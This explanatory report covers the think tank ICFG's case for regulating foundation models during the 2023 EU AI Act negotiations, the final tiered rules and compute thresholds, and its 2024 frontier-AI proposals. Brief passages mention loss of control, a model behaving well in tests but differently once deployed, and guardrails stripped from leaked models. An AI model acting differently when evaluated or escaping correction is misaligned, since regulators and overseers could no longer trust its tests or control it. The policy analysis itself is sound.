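# The International Center for Future Generations and the EU AI Act in 2023

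## What ICFG was and where the AI Act stood in 2023

The International Center for Future Generations (ICFG) was a philanthropically funded think tank that advised EU policymakers on emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI). It opened its Brussels headquarters in September 2023, about three months before the European Union reached political agreement on the AI Act, its general law on AI. The organisation renamed itself the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) at the end of 2024.

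### From Rotterdam to Brussels

The tech entrepreneur Steven Schuurman and the social entrepreneur Laurens de Groot conceived ICFG in 2021, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Our mission*. ICFG's *Our Governance Plan 2021-2025* (2023), updated in September 2023, gives the exact dates. The founders launched ICFG in March 2021, and it became operational in March 2022, with its first recruits and an office in Rotterdam. It became a non-profit association under Belgian law in May 2023 and opened its Brussels headquarters that September, when it was still filling senior posts. A press release of 20 September, *Pawel Swieboda joins ICFG as practice lead for neurotechnology* (2023), introduced Swieboda, the former head of the Human Brain Project, a large brain research programme.

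In 2023, ICFG was a very new organisation that wanted to "equip EU policymakers with the knowledge and tools to rapidly address technological change". It had five technology programmes: advanced AI, neurotechnology, biotechnology, climate engineering and quantum technologies. Two more programmes, on foresight (structured ways of thinking through possible futures) and governance, cut across them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Policy Plan 2026-2028* (2025) no longer lists quantum, and the board has since moved the existing AI work into a separate foundation called Arq, as the organisation announced in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*.

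ICFG called itself a "think-and-do tank", meaning that it would research and publish as a think tank does, and also press for somebody to act on the research. In the governance plan, ICFG committed itself to seeking an observable change in policy, either a new policy or an amended one. This test is hard to pass on a law as heavily lobbied as the AI Act, because so many people can claim credit for the same sentence of the final text. The plan also allowed ICFG to count a contribution to the understanding of an issue, or a part in a decision as "one of numerous external actors at a critical moment", which is a much softer test that almost any organisation in Brussels could pass.

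ICFG changed its name to CFG in the last days of November or the first half of December 2024, a little over a year after the move. CFG's announcement, *Introducing CFG, a brand built for a changing world*, is undated, but the communications chief, Rowan Emslie, wrote it just after the confirmation of a new College of Commissioners, the EU's executive, which the European Parliament approved on 27 November 2024. In *Brand isn't a dirty word* (2024), Emslie explained that the team's deadline was its flagship event, which he dates to 13 December. The invitation, *Flagship Event* (2024), gives the date as 11 December and still uses the name ICFG throughout.

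The organisation changed its name because people found a four-letter initialism hard to remember and Emslie thought "International" went without saying. There was also little brand to lose. In Cast from Clay's *Rowan Emslie, Centre for Future Generations*, an interview with the agency that did the rebrand, Emslie recalled that there had been a logo, four colours and no set mission, although the governance plan does have a section headed "Goal and mission". The announcement puts the organisation's start in late 2023, with a handful of staff, and leaves out the Rotterdam period. Late 2023 is the more useful date for anything to do with the AI Act.

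### What the law was meant to regulate

The AI Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It bans a few uses, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants, and puts lighter disclosure duties on systems such as chatbots. Most systems fall into a minimal-risk class, as SwissCore's *Agreement reached on Artificial Intelligence Act* notes, and the Act leaves those largely unregulated.

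This scheme is hard to apply to a product that has no particular use. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that can serve as the base for many applications. GPT-4, made by the American company OpenAI, is a foundation model, and ChatGPT is an application that runs on it. Other companies might build a recruitment tool and a homework helper on the same model. The recruitment tool is high-risk and the homework helper may not be, so it is unclear how to classify GPT-4 itself. Negotiators in 2023 also used the term "general-purpose AI", which for the Council of the EU meant the finished system built around a model, including its interface and other software. The final Act replaces "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI (GPAI) model".

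The wording determined who would bear the duties. If the law regulated only applications, the small firm with the recruitment tool would be responsible for a model whose training data it had never seen. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models at Stanford University, called that arrangement myopic because the model's provider often also has the bargaining power to dictate the contract.

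The European Commission proposes EU laws of this kind. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then each adopt a position, and negotiators from all three institutions settle the text in closed meetings called trilogues. Staff and officials hold technical meetings between trilogues. A different government chairs the Council every six months and negotiates on behalf of the others. Spain held this role in the second half of 2023.

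### How the positions moved, 2021 to October 2023

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, one month after Schuurman and de Groot launched ICFG. The proposal had no rules for foundation models, which few people outside the field had then heard of. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) describes what the Council did next. Under Slovenia's presidency, it added an article that left general-purpose AI outside the law unless someone sold or used it for a purpose the law covered. Under France's presidency, it accepted some duties for general-purpose AI that might end up in a high-risk system. The Czech presidency then proposed that such AI should meet all the high-risk duties. But the common position governments adopted in December 2022 left the content of those duties to later Commission rules, as Open Future's *The Council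 adopts common position on the AI Act* reported. By then, ICFG had been operating in Rotterdam for nine months.

The Parliament went further in June 2023, a month after ICFG became a Belgian association. Its Article 28b put duties on providers of foundation models regardless of the risk category of the eventual use. A note from the Council of the EU compared this with the Council's own Article 4b, which covered only general-purpose systems that might be used in high-risk systems. Both articles aimed to divide responsibility more fairly between those who make models and those who build on them. The Parliament's text would also have required providers to disclose, among other things, the computing power behind a model, its foreseeable risks, and its results on standard tests.

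Negotiators took up the gap in the autumn trilogues, within weeks of ICFG's arrival. At the session of 2 and 3 October, the Commission orally proposed a compromise, with good practice such as documentation and testing for foundation models in general, and further duties such as outside audits for some of them. The digital-rights group Open Future described the proposal in *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), drawing on press reports. According to Euractiv, the Spanish presidency circulated a paper on 17 October for the next session.

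*Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), from the European AI Forum, an industry group, summarised the three tiers in Spain's paper. All foundation models would have to meet transparency requirements. "Very capable" models, identified by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train them, would have to meet additional requirements. The third tier would cover general-purpose systems with very many registered users.

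The Forum, writing with the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies, objected to using training compute to define the tiers, not to tiers themselves. It argued that compute has no bearing on the risk a model poses, that any fixed threshold would need constant updating, and that companies could easily get round it. It also denied that compute tracks capability at all. That goes too far, because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, which is why regulators use the measure. The complaint about updating is harder to dismiss. The Forum proposed distinguishing between open and closed models instead. Providers that published their model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have few further obligations, while those that kept their model closed would face testing by outside experts before release and independent audits afterwards. Aleph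 Alpha was therefore willing, in late October, to endorse binding duties for at least some foundation models.

Agreement on a tiered approach to foundation models briefly seemed near after the trilogue of 24 October, and the Parliament gave up its demand for the same rules for every model. Gulf News, citing unnamed people close to the talks, reported a preliminary plan to constrain the biggest systems without burdening start-ups, much as the EU's Digital Services Act reserves its strictest rules for the largest platforms. On 5 November Spain followed with draft text that would require every provider to document its model's capabilities and limits and show that it complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also register them in a public database, assess their systemic risks (the risk of large-scale harm) and submit to audits. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying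 Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes a supervision plan that Spain added two days later, under which the Commission alone would investigate and enforce some of these duties and could demand access to a model to do so.

The main open question at that stage was who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the law's entry into force. The Parliament thought the decision too important to delegate and wanted the criteria in the Act itself.

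### November

The talks then broke down at a technical meeting, where several large member states, including France and Germany, asked for the whole approach to foundation models to be withdrawn, and the Parliament's team walked out. Kohn and van Neerven date this to 9 November, but *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, dates it to 10 November. The later date is probably right, because Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, remembered leaving the room on a Friday, and 10 November was a Friday. In the IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Zenner said that the law's chances that day had looked like "maybe 0% or 10%".

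The governments were listening to their own companies. Aleph Alpha and the French start-up Mistral feared that regulation would leave them further behind American and Chinese competitors. On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper, which the news agency Agence Europe covered in *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The three governments wanted a code of conduct for foundation models instead of rules in the Act. Providers would publish technical data sheets on their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would draw up guidelines, and sanctions would come only after repeated breaches. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act update* (2023), the three governments called this "mandatory self-regulation" and preferred it to "untested norms".

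They argued that risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". The argument has some merit, since the whole Act rests on that idea and a separate regime for models fits awkwardly within it. But it holds only if application developers can find and fix faults in the underlying model, and often they can't. It also assumes that binding rules would be expensive, and there was some evidence against this. Stanford CRFM drew up sixteen disclosures for all foundation models, largely from the Parliament's text, and roughly estimated the cost of each, rating thirteen as "minimal cost" and three as "some cost". These were informal judgements that excluded lawyers' fees, and the centre did not estimate the cost of the heavier duties for the top tier. But the estimates were itemised, and the centre invited companies that complained of the burden to be equally specific.

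European businesses were also less united than the three governments' paper might suggest. DigitalEurope, whose members include foundation model developers, opposed a two-tier regime. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized firms, wanted requirements on foundation models, which makes sense if most small firms expect to buy models rather than build them.

The Commission proposed a compromise on 19 November. Its text replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and kept two tiers. All providers would use "model cards" to document how their models work, and providers of models that posed a systemic risk, measured at first by computing power, would accept extra monitoring. The Commission would also draw up non-binding codes of practice. The text did not mention sanctions.

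It did not end the deadlock. A technical meeting on 27 November made no progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The Parliament's negotiators would now accept a code of conduct if it came with some basic obligations and if models with systemic risk faced binding rules on cybersecurity, testing and environmental impact. Spain answered that it would not go beyond codes of conduct, though it had drafted the binding tiers itself only weeks earlier and Stanford CRFM still listed it as a supporter of them on 1 December. Spain may have supported the tiers while refusing them in negotiations, because a presidency has to bargain for the whole Council. France, Germany and Italy hold nearly half the EU's population, and under the Council's voting rules they needed only one more government to block a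 deal.

But there was little time left to negotiate. Belgium would take over the presidency from Spain in January 2024, the Parliament faced elections in June, and Kohn and van Neerven put the practical deadline for an agreement at around February. On 1 December the member states approved a revised mandate for Spain. On the eve of the 6 December trilogue, Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council confident of reaching an agreement* reported that the presidency expected a deal but some governments were sceptical. The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December that included obligations for foundation models.

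ICFG had then had a Brussels headquarters for about three months. It had opened too late for the stages at which an outside group can most easily get words into a law: the Commission's drafting, the Council's common position and the Parliament's amendments. It could still try to persuade the negotiators, but they were meeting in private, and persuading them depended on their knowing who ICFG was. Even a year later, Emslie wrote in *Brand isn't a dirty word* that "almost all of our interactions have been first impressions". The November revolt had, however, reopened the question of whether to regulate foundation models at all, so a newcomer with a view on it still had a few weeks to be heard.

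## ICFG's case for regulating foundation models

In an essay of about 800 words, ICFG argued for keeping foundation models in the AI Act. The essay is now online as the Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future*. The page is undated, but the essay mentions the crisis at OpenAI, which had fired and rehired its chief executive by 22 November 2023, and describes the AI Act negotiations as still under way. ICFG must therefore have finished it between about 22 November and the 9 December deal on the Act.

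ICFG argued that some dangers lie in the foundation model itself and that rules on applications can't remove them. It also argued that leaving models out of the law would burden small firms while a few large developers regulated themselves, that binding rules would help European companies, and that they would let the EU set a standard for other countries. The first two claims matter most, because if foundation models posed no dangers of their own, there would be little reason to regulate them, even if doing so helped small firms.

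### Did the three governments want an exemption?

ICFG wrote that France, Germany and Italy had proposed an approach that "exempts foundation models". This slightly overstates it, because the three governments' *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) did include one requirement, that every developer publish a model card. A governance body could check the cards, and other companies could report breaches to it.

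But a developer that ignored this duty to publish would have faced no penalty at first. Even repeated breaches could have led to sanctions only after an observation period of unstated length and a new impact assessment. ICFG's word "exempts" is therefore nearly right about the consequences of not publishing, though wrong about the duty itself. ICFG was more accurate a few lines later, where it said developers would be allowed to self-regulate. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme technological risks, also used the stronger word. Its *Protect the EU AI Act* accused the governments of "exempting foundation models from regulation entirely".

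The institute also gave more reasons than ICFG why self-regulation would fail. Google researchers had introduced model cards in 2019 and many developers already published them, so requiring them would change little, and a card contains only the developer's own assessment. Companies can also withdraw from voluntary codes, as X (formerly Twitter) did from the EU's code on disinformation. ICFG relied on the OpenAI crisis, arguing that a company with unstable leadership may put speed ahead of safety. This is a fair warning about trusting a company's internal controls, but the Parliament's Article 28b would not have prevented a dispute between a board and its chief executive.

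### Where the danger lies

ICFG was concerned about misuse and "perhaps even loss of control", meaning that people could no longer correct or stop a system. It did not explain how either would happen. The three governments held that the risks come from applications, and defenders of this view compared a general-purpose model to a hammer, whose design does not stop its owner from hitting someone. The Future of Life Institute replied that few products can give people instructions for making malware or spreading a pathogen.

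The governments had a partial answer, because they were willing to accept rules for general-purpose systems such as chatbots. The law could then have covered the company that runs a chatbot without regulating the underlying model. This doesn't work once a developer publishes the model for anyone to download. Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, pointed to studies in which people with full access to a model easily removed its safety layers. No company is then in a position to stop the misuse, so a duty on the developer before release is about the only one that could help.

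ICFG's first claim also had better evidence behind it than ICFG gave. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it published a list of the model's risks, which *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* summarises. The list includes weapons proliferation, cybersecurity and "risky emergent behaviors", as well as more ordinary problems such as bias and false answers. Other developers can't easily dismiss a developer's own list as activism. However, the list is evidence that harm was possible, and only weak evidence of how likely it was in 2023. Loss of control was the more speculative of ICFG's two worries, but lawmakers took it seriously enough to mention problems of control over autonomous models in the final Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* notes.

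### Rooms and buildings

ICFG supported its second claim by saying that regulating only applications is "like inspecting individual rooms while ignoring the building's overall design", and that if the blueprint has a flaw, no room is completely safe.

The analogy understates how much firms can change. A tenant can't move a load-bearing wall, but a firm that builds on a foundation model can filter the model's answers, train it further on the firm's own data or restrict it to a narrow task. Even the Future of Life Institute accepted that application developers can reduce factual mistakes. But these developers have much less power over what the model learned in its original training. The Mozilla Foundation argued that small firms would end up legally required to fix flaws built into the model from the start, and that some might be unable to do so.

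Hacker, a law professor, made the same case with an argument that holds even if the flaw can be fixed downstream. A rule of thumb in law and economics is that the duty to prevent a harm should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, the "least-cost avoider". If a thousand firms build on one model, fixing a flaw once at the source costs less than having each firm fix it. This seems right for faults that appear in every use, such as weak cybersecurity, but it is less persuasive for faults that depend on the use, because the model's developer doesn't know, for example, what a fair shortlist for a nursing job looks like.

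Industry groups mostly wanted the law to stay focused on high-risk uses. The German AI Association (2023), which represented more than 400 firms, criticised both compute thresholds and the idea of singling out models with "systemic risk". But it acknowledged that firms using models for high-risk purposes face a liability risk they cannot manage without proper documentation, and it supported a clear list of minimum requirements for a defined set of model developers. It therefore agreed with ICFG that developers should have some obligations, but disagreed about whether they should only have to describe a model's faults or also look for and repair them.

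### The small firms

ICFG's opponents unintentionally gave some support to its third claim, that small firms would carry the burden. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023), which the trade body issued with national associations, cited Commission data showing that a firm of 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to put a single AI product on the market under the Act. The signatories used this to argue for limiting rules on foundation models to transparency. But exempting the model's developer wouldn't obviously reduce the small firm's cost of marketing a product, and might well increase it if the firm then had to do the testing itself.

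ICFG also claimed that "over 45,000 digital SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises) supported including foundation models in the Act through Article 28b. The number comes from the European DIGITAL SME Alliance and is the size of its network. Nobody appears to have polled the firms. Other campaigners also used the number, including the signatories of AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023). Bathke (2023), in *What does the EU's AI Act mean for Europe's SMEs?*, wrote more carefully that the Alliance "claims to represent" the firms. Bathke also interviewed the co-founder of a Slovak start-up, who leaned towards the three governments' position because an American rival could copy an idea and reach the market first while a European firm waited for approval.

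The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's own position was also narrower than ICFG implied. Before the Parliament wrote Article 28b, the Alliance had already asked for duties to be shared along the supply chain, in *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*. Just before the final trilogue, it proposed in *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* that large, dominant providers should have to pass an assessment by an outside body. The Alliance welcomed deregulation for start-ups and medium-sized firms that made their own models, and its president said the law should regulate models only "if they dominate the market". This supports ICFG's general point about large developers, but not Article 28b, which covered small developers too.

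### European competitors and the missing tiers

ICFG made its clearest mistake in its fourth claim, that Article 28b "introduces a tiered regulatory approach, with larger models facing more scrutiny". The Parliament's article had no such tiers. In *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, Bommasani, Hau and colleagues (2024) compared each requirement in the Parliament's text with the final Act and found that the Parliament treated all providers equally. A law firm's summary, Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023), describes extra duties for generative models, which produce content such as text and images, but these duties depended on what a model did, not its size.

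The tiers first appeared in the autumn trilogues. ICFG may have been using "Article 28b" as shorthand for the foundation model rules under negotiation in late November, but the article's text did not match ICFG's description.

The slip matters because the best objection to ICFG's fourth claim applies to the article as the Parliament wrote it, and much less to a tiered version. In *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel welcomed duties on model providers in principle. But it warned that applying all of them in full to every provider could entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which could afford compliance more easily than anyone trying to catch up. It suggested full duties for "systemically important" models and lighter testing for the rest. ICFG's promise of a level playing field therefore depended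 on tiers, which Article 28b lacked.

Tiers would not fully settle European developers' complaints. The German AI Association feared prohibitive costs and the disclosure of trade secrets. Hacker cited a study by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, which estimated compliance costs at roughly 1% of total development costs for models somewhat less powerful than GPT-4. If that is about right, the rules would not have ruined Mistral or Aleph Alpha. The percentage would probably be higher for a cheaper model, since the paperwork doesn't shrink in proportion to training costs.

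ICFG's reasoning about Mistral and Aleph Alpha was muddled. It found the three governments' position perplexing because the two companies were already struggling against American rivals, and lighter rules for model developers would favour whoever had fewer constraints. But both companies were model developers themselves, so they would have had fewer constraints too. The European companies with the most to gain from model rules were the many that built on other companies' models. ICFG mentioned them and could have based its whole claim on them.

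### A standard for the world

ICFG's last claim was that the EU could become a "trailblazer", in line with a growing global consensus on regulating AI at the foundational level. This is the weakest part of the essay. Governments had just shown their interest by meeting at Bletchley Park to discuss the most capable models, but the three governments could point to international agreement too. They wanted their codes of conduct to follow principles from the G7's Hiroshima process, in which the large industrial democracies were working on a voluntary code for AI developers. What international consensus there was in November 2023 supported the three governments at least as much as ICFG.

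The size of the EU market was a sounder argument. Bruegel expected the EU to be a major user of generative AI and thought this might give it some say over how the technology develops. The final Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. That gives the EU some influence over American developers even if no other country copies the law, though those developers could respond by keeping a model out of Europe.

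### The December deal

The negotiators adopted two tiers of rules. Every provider of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model must keep technical documentation, give firms that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (attacking the model to find its weaknesses), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from much of the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

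The law presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission later estimated that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also place models below the threshold in the upper tier, using criteria such as test results and numbers of users.

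Negotiators settled on the figure late. A presidency note of 28 November, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), put it ten times higher, at 10^26, and according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* negotiators discussed values as low as 10^21. That article also predicts that any compute threshold will become less effective over time, because developers were already getting better results from smaller models by training them on more and better data. The Commission can change the threshold, but this helps only if it keeps pace with such improvements.

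Hacker thought the 10^25 threshold was too high from the start. By his count it covered GPT-4, perhaps Google's Gemini and one or two others. He wanted 10^24, which would also have covered GPT-3.5 and Claude. By August 2024, Bommasani and colleagues had listed eight models from seven developers above the 10^25 threshold, based on outside estimates. One was Mistral Large, from the French company whose complaints had helped cause the November revolt.

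Genna (2024), in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, objected instead to how the Act defines systemic risk. The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities" and defines those as the capabilities of the most advanced models, which is close to circular. In Genna's view, this gives the Commission so much discretion that it could conduct industrial policy by choosing which models to designate. The complaint seems fair, although a precise definition written in 2023 would probably have become outdated.

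Foundation models stayed in the Act under binding rules, which was ICFG's main request. The Act also included the tiers that ICFG had wrongly attributed to Article 28b. The maximum fine was 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, compared with 2% or €10 million in the Parliament's version. But the final Act dropped most of Article 28b's substantive requirements for models below the threshold. The Parliament would have required every provider to reduce foreseeable risks, check its training data for bias and test for safety and cybersecurity. Bommasani and colleagues found that the final Act's only requirement on ordinary models beyond disclosing information concerns copyright. Hacker called these minimum standards "extremely toothless".

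ICFG named no threshold, test or penalty in its essay, so almost any deal with binding duties on large models would have matched it. The match is also not evidence that ICFG influenced the deal, because the Commission had circulated its two-tier compromise on 19 November, before ICFG could have finished writing the essay.

### One CV-screening tool under three texts

Suppose a small firm builds a tool that ranks job applications, using a large model it rents from a developer. The model has learned to mark down CVs with career breaks, which hurts women more than men.

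Under the Parliament's text, both companies would have been legally bound to look for the problem. The developer would have had to examine its data for bias and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights before releasing the model. It would also have had to register the model and write instructions for firms building on it. The small firm would have had its own, heavier duties, because recruitment is a high-risk use. The law firm Sidley thought both companies would probably count as "providers" in an arrangement like this one. *AI Act*, from the law firm CMS, explains that when a company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over the documents the new provider needs to comply.

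Under the three governments' paper, the developer would have published a model card, perhaps with the results of bias studies. The small firm would have had to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems. If it found the card misleading, it could have complained to the governance body, but the developer would have paid no penalty at first.

The final Act falls between the two. The developer must document the model well enough for the small firm to understand the model's limits and meet its own obligations, or risk a fine. If the model is below the threshold, however, the developer has no general duty to look for the bias or correct it. Above the threshold it must deal with systemic risks, but the Act defines those as risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a bias against career breaks may not qualify because small models can have it too. *Regulating Foundation Models in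 the AI Act* raises the same doubt about known risks in general. The small firm will probably have to find and fix the problem itself, though with better information than the governments' plan guaranteed. For this tool, the result is closer to what the German AI Association wanted than to ICFG's inspection of the blueprint.

### The rules in late 2026

The duties on GPAI models have applied since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises them. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission's power to fine these providers began on 2 August 2026. CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, reports that the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are among the signatories of an open letter urging the Commission to make full use of its powers over models with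 systemic risk. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties on the CV-screening firm to 2 December 2027, the date that both the Parliament and the Council wanted, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. For now, the developer of the model has duties under the Act that the maker of the recruitment tool does not, the reverse of what France, Germany and Italy proposed.

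## ICFG's reports on frontier AI

ICFG published its main AI reports in 2024, while it still used its original name. They came out after the December 2023 deal on the AI Act, so they played no part in that year's negotiations, and they mostly concern what the Act left undone. They are far more specific than the 2023 essay. Daan Juijn's *Advanced AI*, a technical briefing from about June 2024 with five recommendations for the EU, discusses the Act the most.

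### Why compute

Juijn wanted the EU to govern AI partly through "compute", the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Training also takes data and algorithms, but Juijn thought compute was much easier to control. Chips can't be copied onto a hard drive the way datasets and algorithms can. Large data centres need so much land and electricity that outsiders can find them. Compute is also easier to measure than the quality of data, because calculations can be counted.

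The supply chain is also very concentrated. According to Juijn's figures, Nvidia had 80–95% of the market for designing AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only supplier of the lithography machines needed to make them. Juijn drew heavily on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), whose central thesis is that governing compute can play an important role in governing AI.

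This is a good argument for some government using compute as a lever, but a weaker one for the EU doing so. Apart from ASML, the companies in Juijn's chart are nearly all American or Asian. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by RAND and CFG, puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing infrastructure at 5%. The EU can still use access to its market as a lever.

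### How quickly a threshold ages

Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Juijn wrote that the compute used to train leading models had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2010. Most of this growth came from spending, which rose 3.1-fold a year, while the amount of computation chips gave for the same price rose about 1.4-fold a year.

If training compute grows 4.2 times a year, it increases tenfold about every 1.6 years (log 10 ÷ log 4.2). GPT-4, released in March 2023, took roughly 10^25 FLOP to train, which is the Act's systemic-risk threshold. If the trend held from there, the largest training runs would have reached 10^26 FLOP in late 2024 and 10^27 in mid-2026, and would be about 200 times the threshold by December 2026.

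The long-run trend is fairly well established. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimated that training compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year up to May 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6, so tenfold growth takes between 1.5 and 1.8 years. But for the period since February 2022 alone, the interval runs from 1.5 to 11.8, so tenfold growth could take anywhere from eleven months to nearly six years. That range is too wide for a law to rely on predicting the exact month in which a model will cross a compute threshold.

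A fixed threshold goes out of date in two ways. As budgets grow, it covers more and more models, including some that are no longer exceptional. As algorithms improve, it misses new models that are as capable as those it used to cover. Juijn cited an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given quality falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in mid-2024 would take about 10^25 by the summer of 2026. CNAS, an American security think tank, estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about a thousandfold in five years once cheaper hardware is included.

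Juijn proposed using "effective compute", meaning the compute a model would have needed without any improvement in algorithms. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 might count as a 10^26 model by 2024 standards. Juijn also wanted the Commission to be able to move a model into a higher tier if its capabilities matched those of the first 10^26 models, regardless of how much compute it had used.

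This is sensible, but it loses part of compute's appeal, because regulators can count FLOP but have to estimate effective compute. Juijn had listed algorithmic efficiency as hard to quantify. In practice the Commission would have to test what a model can do, though compute is still useful for deciding which models to test first.

Effective compute also doesn't account for compute spent after training. Juijn described methods that let a model "think for longer" before answering, and expected developers to train later models on the results. A few months later, OpenAI's o1 made longer thinking a major new way to improve models (Benaich, 2024, *State of AI Report 2024*). The same model can now perform very differently depending on how long it runs, and a training threshold doesn't account for this difference. Juijn argued that compute would remain an important input even if training runs stopped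 growing. That is a good reason to keep track of large data centres, but it doesn't justify a threshold based on training alone.

### The third tier

The AI Office can demand changes to a model that breaks the Act's rules, or remove it from the EU market. Juijn thought these powers were enough for models like GPT-4 but would come too late for their successors. On Juijn's reading, a company that trained a 10^26 FLOP model purely for research wouldn't have to report it. If hackers stole such a model and put it online, nobody could recall the copies, and the AI Office might never learn who had trained it. Juijn also worried that a model could learn to behave well in tests and then behave differently once billions of people were using it.

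The theft scenario is the more convincing of the two because it needs no new capability. A Mistral model had already leaked, and Juijn noted that people had stripped the guardrails from Meta's first Llama model within a day of its leak.

Juijn therefore proposed a third tier of GPAI rules for "severe systemic risk", which the law would presume for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. One possible requirement was that, before training began, outside evaluators check the developer's security and its methods for making the model behave as intended. AI Office staff could then test unfinished versions on site for dangerous capabilities. A training run of that size needed roughly 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at a cost of more than $500 million, so Juijn expected the rules to affect only a handful of companies.

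The evidence for a threshold of 10^26 was thin. Juijn thought it "does not seem implausible" that models one or two generations after GPT-4 could carry out cyberattacks on their own or create serious biosecurity problems, and otherwise relied on the precautionary principle. Juijn called the number tentative and open to adjustment in either direction. If the growth trend held, the largest training runs of late 2026 are about twenty times over the threshold, so it would have needed adjusting by now.

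ICFG made a simpler version of the proposal in an article for Tech Policy Press, now online as the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Act*. ICFG complained that developers of the riskiest models do their own evaluations and report the results, and it asked for mandatory outside evaluations before training and before release. It argued that a company that could spend $100 million training GPT-4 could afford them. The EU has not adopted the third tier.

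### Supercomputers, inspectors and foresight

Juijn recommended that EuroHPC, the EU's shared supercomputing programme, stop trying to compete with the American companies. Its eight supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips, mostly from an older generation, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024. Even if the EU spent €500 million on a single site, which Juijn considered optimistic, it would get only about 20,000 H100s. Juijn wanted EuroHPC to support safety research instead, along with large specialised models for problems such as vaccine development and battery materials, where a smaller budget could still make a difference.

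Juijn was right about the gap, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that industry's share of AI computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20%. The Commission's next big step was to try to close it. In February 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced €20 billion in EU money for an AI investment partnership called InvestAI. Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025) quoted Max Reddel, CFG's advanced AI director, calling the sum "very promising", though ICFG had already proposed something even larger.

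Juijn made a rough estimate of the AI Office's capacity for enforcement. The Office planned to have about 100 employees by the end of 2025. If 20 were technical specialists and half of those worked on enforcement, ten people might have to oversee more than 100 models with systemic risk in 2026. This estimate assumed that the number of models would grow as fast as compute, and Juijn acknowledged that the real number could be much smaller if a few companies pulled ahead. Even with half as many models, each specialist would have five to oversee. Juijn advised the Office to concentrate on the models with the most training compute, plan its hiring around compute trends and get outside help. Hiring would be hard because the Office paid €50,000–60,000 a year for roles that could pay over $400,000 at a large AI company.

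The Commission has since sought some outside help. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported a €9.08 million tender for contractors to help assess the risks of GPAI models. That is about a tenth of what ICFG said it cost to train GPT-4. The Commission also appointed the Act's scientific panel on 1 June 2026, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions.

Juijn also wanted a foresight unit inside the AI Office, to work out what models might be able to do under different scenarios for compute. The Office did not create one at the start, which ICFG called disappointing. Bird & Bird's *Countdown to compliance as EU AI Act set to enter into force* lists the Office's five units in 2024, and none has foresight in its name. In December 2025 Negele and colleagues still found that Europe had "limited strategic awareness of frontier AI progress", and asked for a special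 report to the Commission's president on preparing for AI that matches people at most cognitive work. CFG did some of the foresight itself, producing five scenarios in 2025 of how AI might develop.

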